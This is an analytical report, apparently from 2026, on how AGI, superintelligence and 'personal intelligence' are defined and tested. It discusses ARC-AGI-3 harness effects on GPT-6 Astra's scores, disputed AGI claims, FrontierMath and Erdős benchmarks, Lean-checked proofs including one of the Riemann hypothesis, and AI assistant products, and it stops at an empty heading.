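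One way to stop strengths from compensating for weaknesses is to add gates to a numeric scale. A gate is a minimum score that a system must reach in every domain before it can move up a level, whatever its total. GPT-5 would fall short in one domain, memory storage, if the minimum were 3 points, and in five domains if it were 5. The theory of human abilities gives no reason to prefer either number. The choice is arbitrary unless someone shows that systems just above the minimum can do something important that systems just below it can't.

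A more basic worry about giving human tests to machines is that a few questions may not be enough to estimate a machine's ability. They are enough for a person because related human abilities tend to come together. Someone who can retell a story from last week can usually remember a shopping list too. GPT-5's perfect score in mathematics and zero for storing memories would be a very strange combination in a healthy adult, so the usual correlations don't seem to hold for it. A correct answer to one sample question is therefore weaker evidence that the system could answer similar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem by testing many narrow abilities separately, but it can still arise within each of them.

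### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the third generation of the puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the test consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. A player has to experiment to learn how the game behaves, infer what counts as winning and then plan a series of moves. One game resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover the rules for all of them.

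Before the launch, ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for skill at puzzles. People can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Because this excludes players who gave up, the baseline is probably stricter than a typical person's performance. A system does well by finishing in few actions. This fits Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, with the number of actions standing in for the amount of experience.

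Scores rose quickly. By ARC Prize's revised figures, the best model scored 0.50 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 7.8 per cent for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for it, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

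### Why one model has two scores

The two scores come from different harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness discards the model's reasoning between requests, except for the notes the model keeps. For example, if the model learns on turn 12 that a door opens only after the player touches a blue tile but leaves this out of its notes, it may waste actions rediscovering it. The other harness, the provider adapter, keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so it can retain the discovery about the door even if the model never wrote it down.

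This memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the provider adapter and reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, with 62.7 per cent at "max" in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent at "high" with the adapter. At "high" in the standard harness, Astra scored 54.8 per cent.

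TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system earned the higher score, while the product on sale is a model. This is accurate, but it doesn't invalidate the score. TNW says the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use. The people in ARC Prize's trials also kept their memories from one move to the next, so a model that keeps its reasoning plays under conditions more like theirs. The lower score is the right one for comparing models from different companies, because it comes from the standard harness, which is the same for all of them. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and Astra is still well short of that.

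The harness does invalidate one popular comparison. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9 per cent next to Sol's 7.8 per cent, but OpenAI ran Astra in its own harness, as it discloses in a footnote, while Sol's score came from the standard one. TNW, which had printed the comparison in its launch coverage, points out that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness. That is still a large improvement over Sol.

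Other models also seem to gain a lot from a better harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports large gains for Sol from keeping its reasoning and condensing its conversations. Strands Agents says its own harness software raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent, a claim that needs independent confirmation. If it is correct, a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't distinguish Astra from a model that scored half as much in the standard harness.

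How Astra played may be more informative than its total. In its notes, it invented a shorthand for the objects in each game, their positions and the moves it planned. With the provider adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in their actions than AI even after AI could finish the games, and says it was wrong. In a further experiment, Astra could also write and run code. It wrote a program to find its way through the maze game, then added others for combat and for the patrols. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no scratch pad and could not run code.

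Even so, ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. By ARC Prize's definition, an AGI could learn any human skill, but these games cover a small part of what people learn.

### The argument over Astra

Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't officially call Astra an AGI. But at the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied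 that the term was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a concept for the company's mission, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in 2026 Brockman put himself "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI to be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. His September claim is right if Astra has that breadth. OpenAI's own results leave room for doubt. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. Developers make such tests difficult on purpose, so these scores don't refute Brockman's claim, but they also don't show that Astra can do almost any task of this kind.

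In a podcast interview before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said it was "sort of" here or at least close, the Australian technology magazine Information Age reported. Altman also said that declaring AGI would have no significance. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with him about the term but thought it mattered to OpenAI because he believes the company has to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

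Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he gave no specific definition. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the announcement. He did, which is a reason to check the claim but not to think it false. The missing definition is a more serious problem. Earlier in the year, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved AGI. He meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. If he was still using that definition in September, then by his own account AGI had arrived before Astra was launched.

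In August 2025, analysts at the research and consulting firm Forrester defined AGI as software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies these criteria to Astra. The analysts judge that Astra clearly builds tools and just about learns for itself, though it loses what it learns when the session ends. They consider collaboration its weak point, but still conclude that it has reached "competent AGI", the first of their four stages.

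Publishing the criteria a year in advance was good practice, because nobody could accuse Forrester of fitting them to Astra. However, a system at the first stage works within a specific domain under close supervision, while the definition requires it to act autonomously across domains. The verdict is therefore right by the standard of the first stage, but meeting that standard doesn't show that Astra meets the full definition.

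Marcus agreed that Astra looked like a genuine advance. He had long argued that AI needs explicit, symbol-based models of the world, and he regarded Astra's shorthand as a vindication. But Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that success on ARC-AGI-3 was not proof of AGI, and that the key question was how robust the new ability would be. He expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, had criticised earlier claims of AGI for confusing benchmark performance with real-world flexibility. If the problems Marcus expects appear, his verdict on Astra is right under his 2022 definition, which requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's.

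Marcus also proposed a more specific test, a set of ten tasks for AI that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about at the end of 2024. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus estimated on 6 September that Astra might meet one or two of these criteria. Forrester objects that several of the ten describe something closer to superintelligence. If so, failing them doesn't show that Astra falls short of a well-educated adult, because most well-educated adults would fail them too. Forrester's complaint about moving the goalposts is therefore fair. But Astra wouldn't be an AGI under the definition that Marcus signed in 2025 either, unless it got full marks in all ten domains, including memory storage.

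Walsh told Information Age he was sure that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He thinks there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is general. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that "smarter", in OpenAI's looser description of AGI, is hard to define in measurable terms. She concluded that nobody can establish that Astra is an AGI without a more stable definition.

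Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark is similar to his 2025 view of GPT-5 Pro. He praised that model as a remarkable technical achievement but did not regard it as real AGI, according to TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI*. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* cites Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who uses "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others. It also cites the commentator Manolo Remiddi, who would use "AGI" only for an AI whose output people can trust without checking.

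The definitions in the table would make each verdict right, if the facts about Astra are as the person or organisation believes.

| Who | Verdict on Astra | Definition that would make it right |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | AGI, in his personal view | Able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer, however unevenly |
| Huang | AGI | Able to create one very valuable product, even if it doesn't last |
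| Forrester | AGI, but barely competent | Effective in one domain for days, under close supervision |
| ARC Prize | Not claiming it is AGI | Able to learn any human skill as efficiently as people do |
| Marcus | Not shown to be AGI | As flexible and reliable as a person in open-ended work |
| Walsh | Very doubtful | Equal to people in every cognitive ability |
| Goertzel | Lacks a creative spark | As creative as people, as well as broadly capable |
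| Rebecca Johnson | Public evidence can't establish it | None: she thinks no definition is stable enough to test |

Brockman and Walsh, for instance, could accept the same test results and still disagree, because "almost any task on a computer" allows for some of the failures that Walsh expects. 虎嗅网 argues instead that the dispute would have ended if Astra had really crossed the threshold. This would be a good argument if everyone used the same threshold, but they don't, so some could keep denying that a system is AGI long after it had met everyone else's definition.

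### Could an outsider settle the question?

A regulator or a court might still need a verdict. Aguilera Briones proposes a two-part framework for judging whether a definition is suitable for that purpose. The first part uses five criteria to rate how well the definition could be used to decide a public claim. The second is an audit of who wrote the definition, who has a material interest in the result, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may change the definition later.

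The audit is based on the idea that a definition from someone who profits from a particular verdict may be correct but is less suitable as a public standard. The framework also requires people to state the conditions that a short definition leaves out, such as the access and effort a test allows. The dispute about harnesses was about this kind of condition.

The audit gives mixed results when applied to the Astra dispute. OpenAI wrote the definition in its charter, can change the wording and has a large financial interest in the result. The definition names no outside certifier. TNW reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found that five of OpenAI's published test figures had changed after the launch, including a hallucination rate that went from 4.2 to 2 per cent and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift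 in the last hours before a release, and suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a figure.

ARC Prize does better on verification because it ran Astra itself, published the results at every setting and makes its testing software public. But it said in advance that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI, so no result on the test could settle the question in Astra's favour. A perfect score leads to a harder test, though a poor one can count against a claim of AGI.

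Hendrycks and colleagues' score has a pass mark, other people can do the testing, and none of its authors lists OpenAI as an affiliation. This makes it the most suitable of these tests for an outside judge who accepts the comparison with a well-educated adult. Aguilera Briones doesn't claim that the framework offers a neutral way to choose between definitions, since its criteria reflect a view of what public decisions require.

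An outside judge testing Astra on the ten domains would face the harness problem again when scoring memory storage, where GPT-5 got no points. OpenAI says that in Codex, its coding software, Astra can keep notes when its working text fills up and can search what came before. If a user mentions an address on Monday and Astra finds it in its notes on Friday, it has done what the test requires. But Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability, and they warn that a system may pass some tasks by compensating for an ability it lacks. The judge would have to decide whether searchable notes count as memory, which could change Astra's score by up to 10 points.

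## Superintelligence: how far above people, and at what

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in virtually all the domains that matter to people. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* points out that a person would also count if technology raised their intelligence far enough.

Applying the definition to a real system requires deciding how much better "greatly" means, which humans to use for comparison and which domains matter. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom gives no substantial space to what intelligence is and uses three quite different conceptions of it in the book. This is a particular problem for "greatly", because skill at law, unlike running speed, has no unit in which a machine could be twice as good.

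### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom describes three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. If it ran 10,000 times as fast as a person, it could do four years of research in about three and a half hours. The outside world would seem very slow to it. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, mentions that it might cope by being tiny or virtual. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it is best at jobs that divide into parallel parts. Its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, and it doesn't have to be faster than they are.

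The three forms of superintelligence have to meet different standards. *Speed superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo, requires the fast mind only to do what a typical human mind can do. Whether it would outdo the best experts depends on how far time can replace talent. An average chess player with a year for each move would play much better than usual, but might still miss something that a grandmaster sees in a minute. *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, sets a much higher standard for the collective form, which must vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. If companies and universities count as cognitive systems, it must vastly outstrip them too.

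Quality superintelligence differs from speed superintelligence in practice, and the difference matters for testing. People can check a fast machine's answers later, at their own pace, but if a machine does things that people can't do at any pace, they may not be able to check its answers at all. In principle, a person with enough time and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, so a fast enough person could reproduce whatever a quality superintelligence does. But the person wouldn't need to understand any of the steps, and for a large program the work would take far longer than a lifetime.

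### Better than whom?

The bar for superintelligence is low if the comparison is with the median person. Most people can't read a chest X-ray, draft a will or prove a theorem, so a system with the skills of a newly qualified doctor, lawyer and mathematician would greatly exceed them in all three fields. A company could then call the system superintelligent even though no hospital would let it treat patients unsupervised.

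Good avoided this by requiring his ultraintelligent machine to surpass any person, however clever. But his main conclusion, that the machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", depends on one intellectual activity, designing machines. Nobody designs a modern computer chip alone, so a machine could be far better than the best single engineer and still be much less capable than the industry that built it. Good's conclusion therefore holds only if many copies of the machine work together or one machine surpasses the whole industry. Anyone with enough computers can easily copy software, so copying could probably fill this gap in the argument.

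"Better than all people" can mean better than any individual or better than people working together. Morris and colleagues use the phrase for level 5 of their scale, where a general system is an artificial superintelligence. Their levels are based on percentiles, which rank individuals, so a system can reach level 5 without outperforming a research team. It has to outperform every individual on most tasks, but the margin can be small. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains.

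In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded Inflection AI and now runs Microsoft's AI division, writes that people often use "AGI" to mean an AI that matches humans at every task. He reserves "superintelligence" for an AI that can go far beyond humans.

| Definition | Compared with | By how much | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any person, however clever | Far | All intellectual activities |
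| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Much smarter | Practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans, without specifying which | Greatly | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Bostrom's collective form | Any current cognitive system | Vastly | Many very general domains |
| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | Every individual | Any margin | Most cognitive tasks |
| Suleyman, 2025 | Humans, without specifying which | Far | All tasks |

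### Superintelligence in one field

Suleyman was announcing a new team at Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had until then barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. The team's goal is "humanist superintelligence", which Suleyman describes as advanced AI designed to remain "controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". *Microsoft AI says it'll make superintelligent AI that won't be terrible* (Roth, 2025) reports that he rules out "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy".

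Bostrom's definition doesn't require autonomy, so a system with limited autonomy can still meet it. But Microsoft's description sets no level of ability apart from the word "advanced". Its requirements that the system be controllable and serve people would also fit a good spam filter. "Humanist" describes how the designers want the system to behave, and "personal" in Meta's "personal superintelligence" describes whom it serves.

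Limited breadth is harder to reconcile with the word "superintelligence". Suleyman's three proposed applications are a personal AI companion, help with clean energy and "medical superintelligence". Briefly's *Microsoft creates a team to make 'humanist superintelligence'* reports that the last of these would deliver "expert-level" diagnosis and treatment. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, Expert is two levels below Superhuman. AiNews' *Microsoft’s Humanist Superintelligence* reports that Microsoft's models already achieve 85 per cent accuracy in diagnostic testing, but whether that is above or below the human level depends on how doctors do on the same cases. Expert diagnosis for everyone who can't see a specialist would be very valuable, but it wouldn't be superintelligence even within medicine.

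If the system became far better than every doctor, it would still be a narrow superhuman system in Bostrom's terms, like a chess engine. Microsoft could fairly reply that medicine is much less narrow than chess. A good doctor calms frightened patients, notices when someone is lying about their drinking, and judges whether a new study is any good. A system that greatly exceeded people at all of this would probably be good at many other things, so "medical" would describe the work its owner gave it rather than the range of its abilities.

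### When nobody can mark the exam

Examiners normally know the answers to the questions they set. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has found it increasingly difficult to test AI this way in mathematics. According to its *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving extremely hard problems designed for top human experts.

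The hardest of those problems make up Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. On an earlier version, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems, or 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A second run also solved six, though not all the same ones. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, a revised version released in June 2026 has 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public. The main scores come from the 41 private problems. OpenAI reports 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41, or 97.6 per cent.

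Probably no single mathematician could get 40 of the 41, because the problems come from so many specialities, so Astra has a wider range than any individual. But somebody already knew the answer to each problem, so the score doesn't put Astra above mathematicians as a group. It also leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. Another reason for caution is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, in the earlier version, had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions.

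A contest can substitute for an examiner. When a chess engine beats the world champion, nobody has to understand its moves, because the rules determine who has won. Engines can keep playing each other after people can no longer compete. But a contest ranks only its participants, and most work has no agreed way of winning.

Another substitute is a problem that nobody has solved. A system can't copy the solution from its training data, and if it succeeds, it has done something that everyone who tried before failed to do. Failure is much less informative, because people have failed too.

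The solution still has to be checked, and in mathematics a machine can do it. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step against basic axioms and rejects any proof with a gap. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* considers the worry that one computer is just checking another's work. The article replies that Lean's checker, unlike a language model, works by strict logic, and that it has versions in several programming languages, which are unlikely to all share a bug.

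A proof can be correct but prove a different statement from the one intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a programmer who forgets to exclude it will write a false statement, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the statement as well-formed, and only a person who reads it carefully will notice that it isn't Fermat's.

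The same problem affects recent AI results. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Xena counts 290 results that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, doesn't match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, so there may be two different proofs.

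Hughes, Dennis and colleagues argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. Its output is novel if an observer who stopped learning today would find later products harder and harder to predict. It is learnable if studying the earlier products helps the observer predict the later ones. A good research group meets both conditions for years. A stream of random digits isn't learnable, because the earlier digits don't help anyone predict the later ones. A multiplication table is easy to learn, but it soon stops being novel because the observer can predict the rest of it.

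Open-endedness captures an ability that exams don't test, since a system that only answers questions might never discover anything on its own. It is less clear that open-endedness is essential to superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition would include a machine that answered every question brilliantly and never started a project. Using people as the observers is also a problem. If a machine's discoveries became too advanced for anyone to learn from, it would stop being open-ended to people when it was furthest ahead of them.

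### Sixty-eight problems nobody had solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many hundreds of open problems, and AI companies often announce that their models have solved some. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about.

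Bloom then helped Epoch AI build a more careful test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. Companies also often don't reveal the cost or how much human experts helped. To avoid these problems, Bloom chose 68 conjectures in advance from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, and included only those where a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

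Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. It worked without human help or internet access, but it had mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program checked that the proof was valid and that the model hadn't altered the statement.

Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3 per cent. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. One solution cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, which don't count towards the score, with larger budgets and different software. Across all attempts it solved five, but the computing cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main run.

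One of the additional solutions concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this in two of four attempts, but the solution didn't count because even the cheaper successful attempt cost $405, which was over the budget.

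The score of 3 per cent probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are separate tasks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem. The proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might have solved more of the 68 problems on paper but exhausted its budget before it could formalise the argument.

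Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent, but mathematicians had solved none of them when Epoch AI chose them, so its 66 failures don't show that it is worse than people. Its two successes show that it can sometimes solve, for a few hundred dollars, problems that specialists had tried and failed to solve. The specialists had been solving other problems in the meantime, so these successes don't show that Astra is reliably better than they are.

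By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which credits many of the solutions to OpenAI's October release. The total includes solutions from anyone, at any cost and with any amount of help, so it isn't a score of 25 per cent for any model.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code.

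A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, expressed full confidence in the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own checks on all 175,187 files finished without errors.

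People know that the hypothesis is true, but hardly anyone can yet explain why. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, ran to 265 pages in its draft of 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims, which it doesn't prove, and marks which parts come from the Lean code. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, the proof is certainly novel, but it is too early to say how learnable it is.

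Mathematicians will also have to understand the proof before they can say whether Claude's part in it shows quality or speed. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Claude may have had an idea that no person would have had, or it may have tried known methods in more combinations than anyone had time for. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed may solve even a famously difficult problem.

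The proof doesn't measure what Claude can do unaided, either. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that he contributed earlier. The Erdős benchmark is better evidence of unaided ability because the models worked alone under known conditions, although its results are much less spectacular.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on this as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in mathematics. He may well be right about proving conjectures that people have already stated, but choosing what to prove is a different ability, and none of the 2026 results tests it directly. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Erdős was celebrated as much for his questions as for his theorems, and they quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to discover the right statement than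 to prove it.

### Other fields

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence is close. According to the Swedish news site Omni's *AI-chefen*, he wrote that many physicists would call the atomic bomb simple homework compared with the Riemann hypothesis. Even if they would, the comparison is about difficulty, and Bostrom's definition also requires breadth. Chess was once a standard example of a difficult intellectual task, but machines that mastered it could do nothing else.

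The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has a better argument, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He says people had for decades named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as the warning sign to watch for, so sceptics can no longer say, as they could before November, that AI companies picked whichever famous problems were easy for their models. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI, which Good's argument depends on.

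His condition about testing explains much of the progress in mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out that answers in mathematics are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes. A model can attempt a million proofs during training and find out whether each one is correct. Programming is similar when the programmer can write good tests.

Other fields differ in how quickly and clearly results can be tested. Testing a new AI design may take weeks of training on expensive computers, so a model gets far fewer tries than it does with proofs. Testing a new cancer drug takes years and requires willing patients. A doctor can see that more patients survive without understanding how a machine found the drug, so trials could in principle show that a medical system is better than every specialist, though they would take much longer than checking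 17 million lines of code.

In some domains, people may never be able to demonstrate that a machine is far better than any person, even if it is. If a machine recommends a peace treaty and the peace lasts, nobody can rerun history to test the treaty that the diplomats preferred. If it proposes a fairer tax system, people who disagree about fairness will disagree about whether it succeeded. Diplomacy and tax policy are surely among Bostrom's "domains of interest".

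## Personal intelligence: an AI fitted to one person

Personal intelligence depends on who is using the system. An assistant that has read ten years of one woman's email might plan her holidays very well but be useless to her neighbour. Superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, doesn't depend on the user, because his definition compares a machine with people in general.

Psychologists used the term "personal intelligence" before AI companies did. John D. Mayer uses it to mean a person's ability to understand personality, both their own and other people's. AI companies use it to describe software that draws on facts about its user. Some of that software's mistakes come from lacking the ability Mayer describes.

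### How the companies use the phrase

Google uses "Personal Intelligence" as a product name. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, announced on 14 January that people could connect Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to their Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Woodward, a Google vice president, describes queuing at a tyre shop without knowing his minivan's tyre size. Gemini found the size, suggested an all-weather option because his photos showed family road trips to Oklahoma, and read his number plate from another photo. The feature is off by default. It was first available to paying subscribers in the United States. In May, Google extended the version in its search engine to nearly 200 countries without requiring a subscription, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026).

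Apple was using the phrase "personal intelligence" in 2024. In one of its examples, a user asks when their mother's flight lands, and Siri, the company's assistant, has to find the flight details and check them against live tracking. In June 2026 Apple (2026) announced a rebuilt version, Siri AI, and described it as having "personal context understanding" instead. Siri AI can find the restaurant a friend recommended in a message, or draft an email to the user's manager in short bullet points if the user normally writes to the manager that way. The new wording is more modest and more accurate because it describes what the software can draw on, not how clever it is.

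Meta calls its goal "personal superintelligence". Neither its letter of July 2025 nor Zuckerberg's much longer essay of 10 August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, sets a threshold for superintelligence, which the essay only describes as "beyond human capacity". Zuckerberg promises everyone an agent that works day and night on their health, career, finances and relationships. His own agent monitors his sleep, watches him train, plans recipes for weekend baking with his daughter and orders the ingredients. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, calls this a more domestic vision than that of the other laboratories, whose agents automate work. A person could already plan the recipes and order the ingredients, but Zuckerberg also imagines people discovering drugs to cure a relative's disease, which would be beyond most human capacity. "Personal superintelligence" therefore covers both ordinary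 help and help that nobody can give today.

### Knowledge, service and authority

Three parts of personal intelligence can be measured separately: what the system knows about the user, how well it serves the user's own goals, and what it is authorized to do for them. This division is original to this report.

To measure knowledge, a tester can ask the system questions about the user and have the user mark the answers. Both false beliefs and gaps should count against the system. Woodward gives the example of a man who appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course. Gemini might infer that he loves golf, when he actually goes along because he loves his son. The photos contain plenty of evidence, but interpreting it takes some of the understanding of people that Mayer had in mind.

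Service is harder to measure, because it depends on whether the system's help advances the user's actual goals. The user is the obvious judge of that, preferably after seeing the results. Authority, which is permitted autonomy applied to one person's affairs, is the easiest of the three to measure because it is a list of permissions. For example, the user may let the system read a calendar, send messages to family, or spend up to 50 dollars without asking.

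Familiar examples show how far the parts can differ.

| | Knows the person | Serves the person's goals | May act for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser's profile of a shopper | Very well | Only when they match the advertiser's | No |
| Old friend | Very well | Yes | No |
| Standing order at a bank | One payee and one amount | Yes, a single goal | Yes, one payment a month |
| Secretary of ten years | Very well | Yes | Yes, within limits |

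None of the three parts requires superhuman ability. The secretary does well on all of them without being better than other people at anything. Software can search ten years of email much faster, which makes the help quicker and cheaper, but a slower search would find the same hotel booking.

A system's ability limits how well it can serve a difficult goal. If a man wants a cure for his daughter's disease and no doctor has one, an assistant that knows everything about the family still can't supply it. "Personal" describes who directs a system and "superintelligence" describes how able it is, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. Zuckerberg's baking agent shows that Meta's software can follow a family's routine, which isn't evidence of superintelligence. Similarly, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't evidence that Claude knows its user's personal details.

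In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) calls Google's product "a significant step on our journey towards AGI". That is doubtful, because the feature mainly gives Gemini more information for tasks it could already do. It would be a step towards AGI if it let Gemini store new memories, but finding an old email to answer a question is closer to searching than to learning.

### Five levels of assistant

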